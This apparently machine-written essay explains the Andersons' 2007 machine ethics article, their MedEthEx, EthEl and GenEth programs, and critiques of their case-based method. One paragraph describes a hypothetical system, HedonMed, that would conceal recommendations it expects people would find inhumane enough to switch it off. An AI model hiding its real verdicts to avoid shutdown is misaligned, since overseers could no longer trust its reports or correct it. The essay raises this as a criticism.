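# Anderson and Anderson's 2007 article "Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent" and the early machine ethics program

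## The 2005 symposium and the argument of the 2007 article

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, published *Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent* in December 2007 in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They argued that machines that act on their own among people should contain explicit ethical principles, and they described two small programs for medical settings that used such a principle. The article is still useful because it brings together the early case for the field, the objections to it and the methods researchers were then trying. It grew out of a 2005 symposium, and AIhub's conference report *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) traces much of the later work in the field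 to the discussions at that symposium. Researchers still publish surveys of the subject, such as *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025).

### Basic terms

Machine ethics is the research program that aims to make machines behave ethically. Computer ethics, an older field, deals with how people use machines, such as when they copy software or invade someone's privacy. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) illustrates the difference with driverless trains. Suppose one runs out of control towards a fork, with five railroad workers on one track and a child on the other. With no driver to choose, the control system determines which track the train takes, but the driverless trains of 2006 had no way to treat this as an ethical matter.

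The philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College supplied the field's best-known vocabulary. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished several kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar that reduce the demand for slave boys. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum, is constrained by its design to behave well but does not represent ethical principles. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do, even when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, and the Andersons adopted that goal. He also allowed that implicit and explicit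 agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

The article uses three ideas from moral philosophy. Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. For example, the duty to help the victim of an accident overrides the duty to keep a promise to meet a friend. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's method of drawing principles from judgments about cases, testing them on further cases and revising them.

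### From a workshop paper to a symposium

In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that when the Andersons first thought of machine ethics, around the turn of the century, most people took it for science fiction. The project's first purpose was therefore to produce evidence that a machine can raise ethical concerns long before it is fully autonomous, that a program can represent and compute ethics, and that principles can guide a machine's behavior. The Andersons kept to immediate, practical problems in the hope of persuading doubters.

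The Andersons wrote their first paper on the subject, *Towards Machine Ethics* (2004), with Chris Armen and presented it in San Jose at an AAAI workshop on organizations of software agents. Two early readers, Rzepka and Araki, describe in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005) how they looked up the philosophers it cited and discovered that their language software at Hokkaido University already relied on very old ethical theories.

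The Andersons then chaired an AAAI symposium on machine ethics, held from November 4 to 6, 2005, in Arlington, Virginia. It was one of eight meetings in AAAI's fall series. Another covered AI in the care of the elderly, the field the Andersons soon turned to. The technical report, FS-05-06, contains 19 papers and a preface, according to its published contents list (AAAI 2005). Some contributors proposed systems to build, including a mobile robot guided by utilitarian principles. Others wrote about Asimov's laws of robotics or the legal status of a nonbiological machine, and one paper took a critical view of comparing machine ethics with human ethics. The organizers rejected Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines but offered him a poster, according to his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*.

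Several of the symposium's contributors wrote again for a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which the Andersons edited in the summer of 2006. In 2007 the Andersons published a report on the symposium in *Minds and Machines*. By the time of the *AI Magazine* article, they had a small literature to survey and several years of objections to answer.

### Why machines would need ethics

Anderson and Anderson's most direct reason for the field was that machines acting without a person at the controls can hurt people, and their makers have to prevent this. South Korea had assembled more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. A car had driven itself across 132 miles of desert in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the US Army was developing armed robotic vehicles. The household robots did not arrive on schedule, but the argument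 does not depend on when they arrive.

The Andersons also worried that, without safeguards, society might not allow AI research to continue. They thought the public's unease about intelligent machines, reflected in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix*, comes from a fear that the machines will behave badly. The computer scientist Bill Joy had urged people in 2000 to give up the most dangerous technologies. The Andersons thought machine ethics was more realistic, partly because society might be unable to stop every researcher even if it wanted to. This argument will mostly persuade readers who already want the research to continue.

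Their remaining reason was that ethicists often test theories on artificial examples, or on none, whereas a programmer has to settle every detail of how a theory applies to a case. The Andersons quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest." They proposed to start with biomedical ethics, where hospitals and ethics boards had forced people to discuss actual cases and some consensus had begun to form. Medicine is also convenient because its goal, the patient's health, is ethically defensible in itself, while in business the goal may be to make as much money as possible, with ethics only as a limit.

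### The case for explicit principles

Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that the risk of harm shows a need for at least implicit ethical machines, but not necessarily explicit ones, which would be much harder to build and perhaps impossible. They argued for attempting explicit ones anyway, mainly because a machine that holds a principle can cite it to justify its actions. People can then judge the principle, and if it seems reasonable, they have some ground for trusting the machine. The Andersons compared this with Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it.

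Anderson and Anderson also argued that a programmer who specifies the correct response to each situation will miss some situations. A machine with a principle can use it to work out an answer in circumstances that nobody foresaw and even, they claimed, in new domains. Allen and colleagues made a similar argument from engineering. They noted that hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, build the parts of a modern system, so no one person may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. They concluded that the system itself needs some capacity to assess its options.

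The claim about new domains is the weakest part of this case. A principle yields an answer wherever someone can fill in its terms, but the answer may still be wrong. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, is explicit and sounds sensible. Yet Moor pointed out that a robot that took it literally might leave its owner to prevent harm elsewhere, or obstruct the owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Rzepka and Araki noticed that their robot would not even understand the verb "harm." Moor thought the most serious objection to the field was probably that computers lack common sense, because so much ethical judgment depends on it.

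The Andersons' own writing supports a more modest claim, because they expected medicine, law, business and journalism to need slightly different sets of duties. A principle drawn from one field may therefore leave out something important in another. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Susan Anderson describes principles that a machine learns for a particular domain with a limited number of ethically relevant features. A stated principle does not guarantee good behavior in a new domain, but it has a real advantage over rules that nobody can state, because people can read it before the machine acts on it and correct it if they find it bad.

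### Objections and replies

Some philosophers doubted that anyone could compute ethics. Anderson and Anderson answered with act utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham had long before treated as a kind of moral arithmetic. For each possible action the program needs a list of the people affected and, for each of them, the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (say from 2 to −2), its duration in days and its probability. It then computes

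total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

over all those people and selects the action with the highest total. Suppose that an action has an even chance of giving one person a strong pleasure (2) for three days, and is certain to give another person a mild displeasure (−1) for one day. Its total is 3 − 1 = 2. The Andersons thought that a machine might follow the theory better than people do, because it would make fewer slips in the arithmetic, need not favor itself or its friends, and could examine more of the available actions.

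A machine can do the utilitarian calculation once it has the numbers, but obtaining them is harder. The Andersons set that task aside as a problem for AI research in general, adding that a human utilitarian needs the same information. They did not want utilitarian machines, because utilitarianism can allow one person to be sacrificed for the greater good of others. It also ignores what people deserve for their past conduct, since only future consequences count. They preferred Ross's duties, some of which concern consequences and others rights and justice. But Ross left no procedure for cases in which duties conflict, which again raises the question of whether ethics can be computed. The Andersons had a program learn a procedure from cases, in the spirit of Rawls. Moor's reply does not depend on any particular theory. If no algorithm for ethics exists, people evidently manage without one,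 and a robot might use whatever procedure they use.

Other critics held that only a being with consciousness, free will and feelings can be a moral agent. Steve Torrance, in a paper for the symposium, argued that only organic beings are genuinely sentient and that moral appraisal applies only to sentient beings. Anderson and Anderson replied by separating right action from responsibility. Holding a machine responsible would require showing that it has intentions and some kind of free will, but a machine needs neither to do the right thing and cite an acceptable principle for it. Moor compared such machines to chess programs, which play well without consciousness, and suggested that people could repair a robot that misbehaves where they would punish a person. Allen and colleagues likewise put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely moral. They observed that a toaster that catches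 fire can harm the people in the house even though nobody blames the toaster.

The Andersons found emotion a harder problem, because they agreed that acting morally requires sensitivity to suffering. Humans get this sensitivity through empathy. The Andersons suggested that a machine might learn to take suffering into account without feeling anything, and that it would also lack the emotions that lead people to act against their principles. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard disagreed, citing Antonio Damasio's finding that people who lack emotion repeat bad decisions or cannot decide in time. The Andersons replied that humans may have evolved to rely on emotion in making decisions, but that this need not be the only way to make them. They had no experimental support for this reply, so it remains a conjecture.

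Separating right action from responsibility also weakens one of the Andersons' arguments. By their account, Kant praised the agent who consciously follows a principle. A machine without consciousness cannot meet that standard, so their case for explicit agents has to rest on the practical value of reasons that people can check. The separation also does not settle who should be held responsible for the damage when a machine acts wrongly. Allen and colleagues listed this as an open question and asked whether building such machines should wait for an answer.

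Relativists object that no single correct action exists for a machine to compute, because right and wrong depend on the society or the individual. Anderson and Anderson responded that most ethicists reject relativism, since a relativist cannot condemn slavery in a society that approves of it, or even call tolerance good without qualification. They also distinguished ethics from local customs, which a machine may respect. Their reply shows that relativism has consequences few people will accept, but it gives a designer no test for telling a custom from an ethical matter, and societies often disagree about which is which.

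The Andersons gave a more useful answer to the objection that experts disagree, for instance about abortion. They argued that disagreement does not make all views equally correct and need not stop work on questions where ethicists agree. Because a machine's ethics can be no more complete than accepted theory, it should allow for updates as ethicists resolve disputes, and consistency matters more than completeness. The Andersons could only hope that machines would seldom have to act in the disputed areas. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) objected to building a system on experts' intuitions, because it would have to handle conflicts among them. They proposed deriving principles instead from the conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent.

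Critics within AI said that no machine was yet sophisticated enough to need ethics, and that no company would risk the liability of selling one that made ethical decisions. Anderson and Anderson countered that machines with enough autonomy already existed and that their makers already bore the liability, which an ethical component could reduce. Moor cautioned that a person may want to make some decisions herself, such as what to have for dinner, even if a robot would choose well. He thought there was a better case for using a robot in something like the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, where the people in charge had distributed help badly.

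### The rival methods of 2005 to 2007

Researchers who accepted the goal still disagreed about where a machine should get its ethics. Rzepka and Araki proposed to take it from the public. Their program searched Japanese web pages for the usual consequences of an action and for people's feelings about it, comparing how often words such as "liked" and "loved" appeared near a phrase with how often "disliked" and "hated" did. It could detect, for example, that people like beer but not warm beer. Rzepka and Araki asked whether machines "imitating millions not few" would be safer than machines that obey a few experts, and planned to test the idea on a simulated household robot that meets an intruder. The Andersons doubted that users would be content with average conduct from a machine. Rzepka and Araki themselves worried that most people who meet an intruder might get scared and do nothing, and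 that the robot would learn to do the same.

Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable according to motives and consequences. The network classified new cases plausibly. Guarini nevertheless concluded that principles are necessary, because an agent needs them to question and revise what it first learned. The Andersons worried that such a network is oversensitive to its training cases and cannot give arguments for its classifications. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini agrees that the network alone cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone.

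Bruce McLaren's approach was closer to casuistry, which settles new cases by comparing them with old ones. His program Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about telling the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, or more strongly to one. Its successor, SIROCCO, retrieves past cases and principles relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics, but it did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. McLaren let neither program make decisions because he considered ethical problems too ill-defined. The Andersons thought this was too cautious, because problems in a narrow domain might be definable and advice consistent with earlier decisions would help people.

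*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot perform only those actions that it can prove permissible under an ethical code. People choose the code and translate it into a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. In the paper's example, one hospital robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five others, and a second could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. Of four candidate codes, only one allowed a proof that both patients would receive proper care. The Andersons questioned the practical relevance of such logics and the efficiency of the programs.

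Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged a deeper problem, which arises when people break their duties. Let O mean "it ought to be that," s mean "Jones performs the surgery" and t mean "Jones tells the patient that he will." Suppose O(s), O(s → t), that Jones ought not to tell the patient if he does not operate (¬s → O(¬t)), and that he does not operate (¬s). Standard deontic logic then yields both O(t) and O(¬t), a contradiction, although the situation is possible. They were working on logics that avoid this. They also conceded that their method does not work where people cannot formulate an ethical code, and advised against using robots for life-or-death tasks in such areas.

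In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), a reprint of his contribution to the 2006 special issue, Thomas Powers starts from the idea that rules suit computers and that Kant's categorical imperative offers a procedure for producing ethical rules. The machine takes a maxim, meaning a personal rule of action, and checks for contradictions that would arise if everyone followed it, including contradictions with the maxims it has already accepted. Powers conceded that the test alone might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The Andersons asked why the machine should reject a new maxim that conflicts with an old one merely because the old one came first.

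Anderson and Anderson placed their own method between the case-based and rule-based approaches. They began with a few duties and had a program learn which action is preferable when those duties conflict, using cases on which ethicists agree. They also reported a common criticism of this method, that its simple way of describing a dilemma might not be enough for more varied cases in other domains.

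## How the prototype advisors worked

### Jeremy and W.D.

The Andersons began with act utilitarianism, which they later described in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011) as ideally suited to showing that a machine can compute the right action in a moral dilemma. Their first program, Jeremy, is named after Bentham. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the user enters an action and the people it affects, then chooses how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely it is. Jeremy scores the pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the likelihood as 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely). It then calculates each action's total using the 2007 article's formula, leaving out how long the pleasure lasts.

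Suppose a woman is deciding whether to drive her father to a family party. He is somewhat likely to enjoy it very much (2 × 0.5 = 1), the hosts are very likely to be somewhat pleased (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), and she is very likely to find the drive somewhat unpleasant (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8). Going scores a total of 1. If they stay home, her father is very likely to have a somewhat pleasant evening (0.8), the hosts have a small chance of being somewhat disappointed (−0.2), and she does not mind either way (0). Staying home scores 0.6, so Jeremy recommends the party.

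Anderson and colleagues wanted a theory that is consistent, complete and practical and that agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They rejected act utilitarianism because they thought it failed the last requirement, though only that one. For example, Jeremy would recommend killing one person over letting five die if the killing were very likely to save the five. With each death counted as −2 and each rescue as 2, the killing scores (5 × 2 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.8) = 6.4.

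A companion program, W.D., instead used Ross's seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favors, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) presents W.D. as the team's response to critics of act utilitarianism. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2020) points out that moral rules can conflict and can be hard to rank by importance. Ross had left such conflicts to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing.

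### The dilemma in MedEthEx

With MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, the team tried to learn a decision procedure from cases. It handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on the patient. The team built an advisor first partly because a human user could supply the facts of the case and would still make the final decision.

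The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The dilemma involves every principle in the book except justice: nonmaleficence (do not harm the patient), beneficence (promote the patient's welfare) and respect for autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences, and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, irrational fears or the effects of medication.

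Each action receives a score on each duty. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence if it is likely to lead to severe harm that treatment could have prevented, −1 for some harm and 0 for none. Trying again scores 2, 1 or 0 in the same cases. Beneficence works the same way, with the patient's quality of life in place of harm. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's to get the duty differentials. For a fully autonomous refusal, for example, the autonomy differential in favor of accepting is 2 − (−1) = 3.

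A doctor can use the finished advisor without knowing this scheme. The doctor answers questions about the case, and MedEthEx converts the answers into scores, applies the learned principle and presents its recommendation with a justification.

### Learning from four cases

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. The doctor should accept.
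- A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept, because too little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and the doctor believes that he refuses out of depression. The doctor should try again.

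The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −2, −2, 2 | 2, 2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| Virus | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Cancer | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, −1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Facial growth | 0, −2, 1 | 0, 2, −1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

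The program uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to learn when one action "supersedes" another, or is ethically preferable to it. Each training case supplies a positive example and, with the two actions reversed, a negative one. In the antibiotic case, "accept supersedes try again" is true and "try again supersedes accept" is false. The program starts from the most general rule, that every action supersedes every other. This rule covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones, so the program adds and narrows clauses until they cover only the positive examples. It ended with four clauses, each setting a minimum for the three differentials. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

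| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy clause | at least −4 | at least −4 | at least 3 |
| Low-stakes clause | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Harm clause | at least 1 | at least −4 | at least −2 |
| Benefit clause | at least −4 | at least 3 | at least −2 |

One action supersedes the other if its differentials satisfy any of these clauses. Since −4 is the lowest possible differential, a minimum of −4 has no effect. Every other minimum is one point above a value in one of the negative examples. For instance, the benefit clause requires a beneficence differential of at least 3 because the program had to exclude the reversed virus case, where the differential is 2.

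Under this principle, a health-care worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, although ethicists' judgments already implied it.

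### The 18 possible cases

The dilemma has 18 possible cases (2 levels of autonomy × 3 of harm × 3 of lost benefit). The table shows the answer to each case and the clause that produces it. Asterisks mark the training cases.

| Refusal | Harm if accepted | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | None | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy) |
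| Fully autonomous | Some | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy) |
| Fully autonomous | Severe | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy) | Accept (autonomy)* |
| Not fully autonomous | None | Accept (low stakes) | Accept (low stakes)* | Try again (benefit)* |
| Not fully autonomous | Some | Try again (harm) | Try again (harm)* | Try again (harm, benefit) |
| Not fully autonomous | Severe | Try again (harm) | Try again (harm) | Try again (harm, benefit) |

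In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), the Andersons work through one of the cases they had not used to train the program. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and understands the consequences, but the likely complications are not severe. Accepting the refusal scores −1, −1 and 2, and trying again to change the patient's mind scores 1, 1 and −1. The differentials in favor of accepting are therefore −2, −2 and 3. The 3 satisfies the autonomy clause, so the doctor should accept the refusal.

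When the refusal is not fully autonomous, the doctor should accept it in only two of the nine cases, which involve no harm and at most a moderate loss of benefit. In the other seven, the doctor should try again.

Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights cannot express the relations between the duties in MedEthEx, and two of the training cases confirm this. Let h, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal has the greater weighted sum only if 3a > 4h + 4b, so a must be more than h + b. In the cancer case, trying again has the greater sum only if 2h + 2b > 2a, so a must be less than h + b. No set of weights satisfies both conditions. The learned clauses select the correct action in both cases because they treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive whatever the scores on the other duties. Dyoub and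 colleagues describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum, but the learned clauses do not work this way.

### EthEl

The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a program for the care of elderly people. Unlike MedEthEx, which only advises a person, EthEl acts on its own conclusions. It decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer if the patient ignores or refuses the reminder. The Andersons regarded notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again in the original dilemma.

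The overseer, probably a doctor, enters when the medication is due, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, how many hours until that harm occurs, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours until that benefit is lost. EthEl uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time, raising those for reminding and lowering those for not reminding gradually. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, it does the same for notifying and not notifying. It reminds the patient or notifies the overseer as soon as the principle favors doing so.

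Suppose that missing a drug will cause considerable harm after four hours, that the scores change at a steady rate, and that the refusal is not fully autonomous. Over the four hours, the nonmaleficence score for acting rises from 0 to 2, while the score for not acting falls from 0 to −2. The differential therefore grows by one point an hour and satisfies the harm clause after one hour. If the drug instead prevents no harm but offers a great benefit, which the patient will lose over the same four hours, the beneficence differential has to reach 3, so EthEl waits three hours. For a moderate benefit, the differential never rises above 2, so EthEl does not act. For a moderate harm, the differential reaches the required 1 halfway through the period. So any harm eventually leads to a notification, but a loss of benefit does only when the benefit is great.

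The Andersons saw support for this difference in Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help. The difference also depends on which training cases they chose. The program learned from the virus case that a moderate loss of benefit is not enough, but it had no training case showing that a moderate harm might not be enough either.

EthEl's treatment of autonomy is less clear. The overseer enters information about the drug but not about the patient's reasons for refusing it. Because the principle never permits a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal, EthEl must presume that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, or it would never notify anyone. That presumption is reasonable for a patient who forgets, but not for one who understands the risk and declines. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, illustrate EthEl with an autonomy score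 of 2 for not reminding and −1 for reminding. They add up each action's three scores, so reminding eventually gets the higher total as the risk grows. Under the learned clauses, however, the 3-point difference in autonomy would keep EthEl silent indefinitely.

### How strong the evidence is

The learned principle gave the right answer in all 14 cases that the program had not seen, and the Andersons offered this as preliminary support for their method. The test was easy, because 12 of the 14 answers follow from the training cases by one commonsense inference, which Anderson and colleagues describe. If an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case where every differential favors it at least as much. For example, a doctor who should accept an autonomous refusal that will lead to death should also accept one that will lead to mild discomfort. The other two cases involve refusals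 that are not fully autonomous and that risk some or severe harm but no loss of benefit. For these, the program had to generalize from the cancer case, which combines harm with lost benefit, and it did so correctly.

The answers came from a discussion of similar cases in a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The team assumed that other bioethicists agreed and did not survey them. Because the same sources supplied the training and test answers, the result shows that four clauses can summarize one body of opinion, but not that the opinion is correct. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider this a general difficulty for the field, since people have no agreed standard for judging moral machines. The Andersons planned a further test in which evaluators would compare the machine's decisions and principles with those of a trained ethicist.

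Most of the difficult judgments also come before the principle is applied. In the case of the facial growth, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind because he attributes the refusal to depression. If the doctor thought the patient had calmly accepted his appearance, the autonomy score for accepting the refusal would rise from 1 to 2, and the answer would change to accepting it. MedEthEx's questions may help a doctor think this through, but the principle cannot correct a mistaken diagnosis.

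Outside the 18 cases, the clauses can contradict each other. Suppose one action prevents severe harm, the other brings a great benefit, and they do not differ on autonomy. The harm clause makes the first action preferable, and the benefit clause makes the second. This never happens in the original dilemma, where the autonomy scores always differ by 2 or 3. Anderson and colleagues treated the clauses as provisional and expected to revise them when new cases exposed mistakes. The principle would need such a revision before anyone used it in a different kind of dilemma.

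### Objections to the method

To support their objection to relying on intuition, Hooker and Kim cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's moral judgments, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better than others. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and does not test their intuitions. Hooker and Kim also quote a 2011 passage in which the Andersons maintained that people gain expertise by thinking long and deeply about ethics, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas.

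The method also gives no answer where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson replied that describing a disputed case in terms of duties and scores may resolve the dispute, or at least show exactly what it is about. Until a dispute is resolved, they said, people should probably not let machines act in that area. Hooker and Kim answered that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, one of EthEl's two options is always to do nothing.

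Hooker and Kim next object that the weight of a person's autonomy would have to depend on how many people profit from violating it, and they see no reason why it should. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which raises the share price and benefits 10,000 stockholders. If each stockholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough.

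The Andersons could reply that MedEthEx does not add up benefits in this way, since its beneficence score stops at 2 and its autonomy clause applies no matter how large the benefit is. But Anderson and colleagues intended each score to reflect the number of people affected as well as the intensity and duration of the effect, and all their training cases concern a single patient. The method allows them to add duties and finer scores, so they could train MedEthEx on cases like the manager's. Until they do, MedEthEx offers no guidance on how to weigh one person's autonomy against the interests of many.

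Hooker and Kim also denied that notifying an overseer violates a patient's autonomy. In their view, an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with something another person has coherent reasons to do. A patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but the notification does not stop the patient from doing anything. It would be different if the institution withdrew privileges from patients who refuse medication, but even then the patient's informed consent on admission would make notification acceptable. The Andersons could answer that their broader sense of autonomy includes control over one's own treatment, so even questioning a decision counts against it slightly. Asking for consent in advance, as Hooker and Kim suggested, would still be useful because it would give EthEl information about the patient's wishes that its inputs lack.

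Lucas and Comstock defend a form of utilitarianism instead. They propose an imaginary agent, HedonMed, that looks for an action whose consequences for everyone's happiness are good enough, not necessarily the best. When it lacks time or information, it uses rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. Lucas and Comstock say that their theory reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' in the case of the elderly patient, but the two systems could reach different verdicts later. EthEl would never override a fully autonomous patient, whereas HedonMed would on the rare occasions when welfare required it. A doctor following their theory would leave Paul in tolerable pain if Peter, nearby, needed the same medication to survive.

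Lucas and Comstock accuse the Andersons of begging the question when they praise Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions," because utilitarians dispute whether those exceptions are justified. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Ross's theory is superior. The Andersons could reply that their exceptions come from judgments about cases, which they are willing to revise, and that HedonMed would start from the same expert judgments. HedonMed would also need far more information about everyone affected than Jeremy did, and Lucas and Comstock concede that the necessary technology does not yet exist.

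Another disadvantage of their proposal is that users could not be sure HedonMed's stated recommendation was the one its theory supported, because HedonMed would withhold any verdict it predicted people would find so inhumane that they would switch the system off. By contrast, anyone can read the Andersons' four clauses and dispute them.

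## What became of the program after 2007

### From EthEl to a robot

The Andersons next programmed EthEl's principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described the work in *Robot Be Good*, an article for *Scientific American* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010). Nao cost about $9,000, according to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*. The robot could find a patient, walk over with the medication, talk to the patient and email an overseer if the patient refused. As far as the Andersons knew, no earlier robot had used an ethical principle to determine its actions.

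In the article, the principle is that Nao should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The earlier papers also required that the patient's refusal not be fully autonomous, a condition that determined the answer in half of MedEthEx's 18 cases. Under the article's wording, Nao would email the doctor even about a patient who understood the risk and had good reasons to refuse.

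Anderson and Anderson also imagined a day's work for a more capable robot. It charges its battery, then goes round the residents offering help. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm overrides its other tasks. At 10 a.m. it takes a patient his medication. When nothing else is pressing, it returns to the charger. The Andersons acknowledged that this would require a more complicated principle than Nao had.

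In 2011 the Andersons edited *Machine Ethics*, a Cambridge University Press collection of many of the field's early papers. In the introduction, they describe a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot then in production. The robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and lectures her on taking her medicine, while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. When she has guests and sends it away, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The example supports their claim that even simple machines raise ethical problems, although a designer could fix most of them by changing the robot's script.

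Contributors McLaren, Seville and Field were uncomfortable with machines making ethical decisions. Susan Anderson wanted machines to do so eventually, but she gave a further reason for starting with advisors. A machine that acts on moral principles has to determine whether its own interests count, while an advisor only has to consider how people should treat each other.

### GenEth

MedEthEx started with three duties and fixed scales that its makers had chosen. To extend the method to other fields, the Andersons also needed a way to find the duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented GenEth, a program that does this in dialogue with an ethicist. GenEth begins with no duties. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features and says which of two actions is preferable. GenEth then infers a duty to maximize a feature present in the better action or to minimize one present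 in the worse action.

GenEth also looks for contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist judges them differently, either one judgment is wrong or the description leaves something out. The ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale for an existing one. The program then learns a principle much as MedEthEx did.

The Andersons illustrated this with a car that can take control from its driver. The table lists their six cases and the main change each brought.

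| Situation | Preferred action | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | A separate clause for staying in lane |
| The driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | Duties to keep to the speed limit and prevent harm to people |
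| The driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | Wider scales for collisions and harm |
| The driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | A wider scale and a clause for speeding |
| The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | Stricter conditions on harm |

The final principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm to people. It is also preferable if it keeps closer to the speed limit without doing more than one point worse on harm, or if it does no more than one point worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

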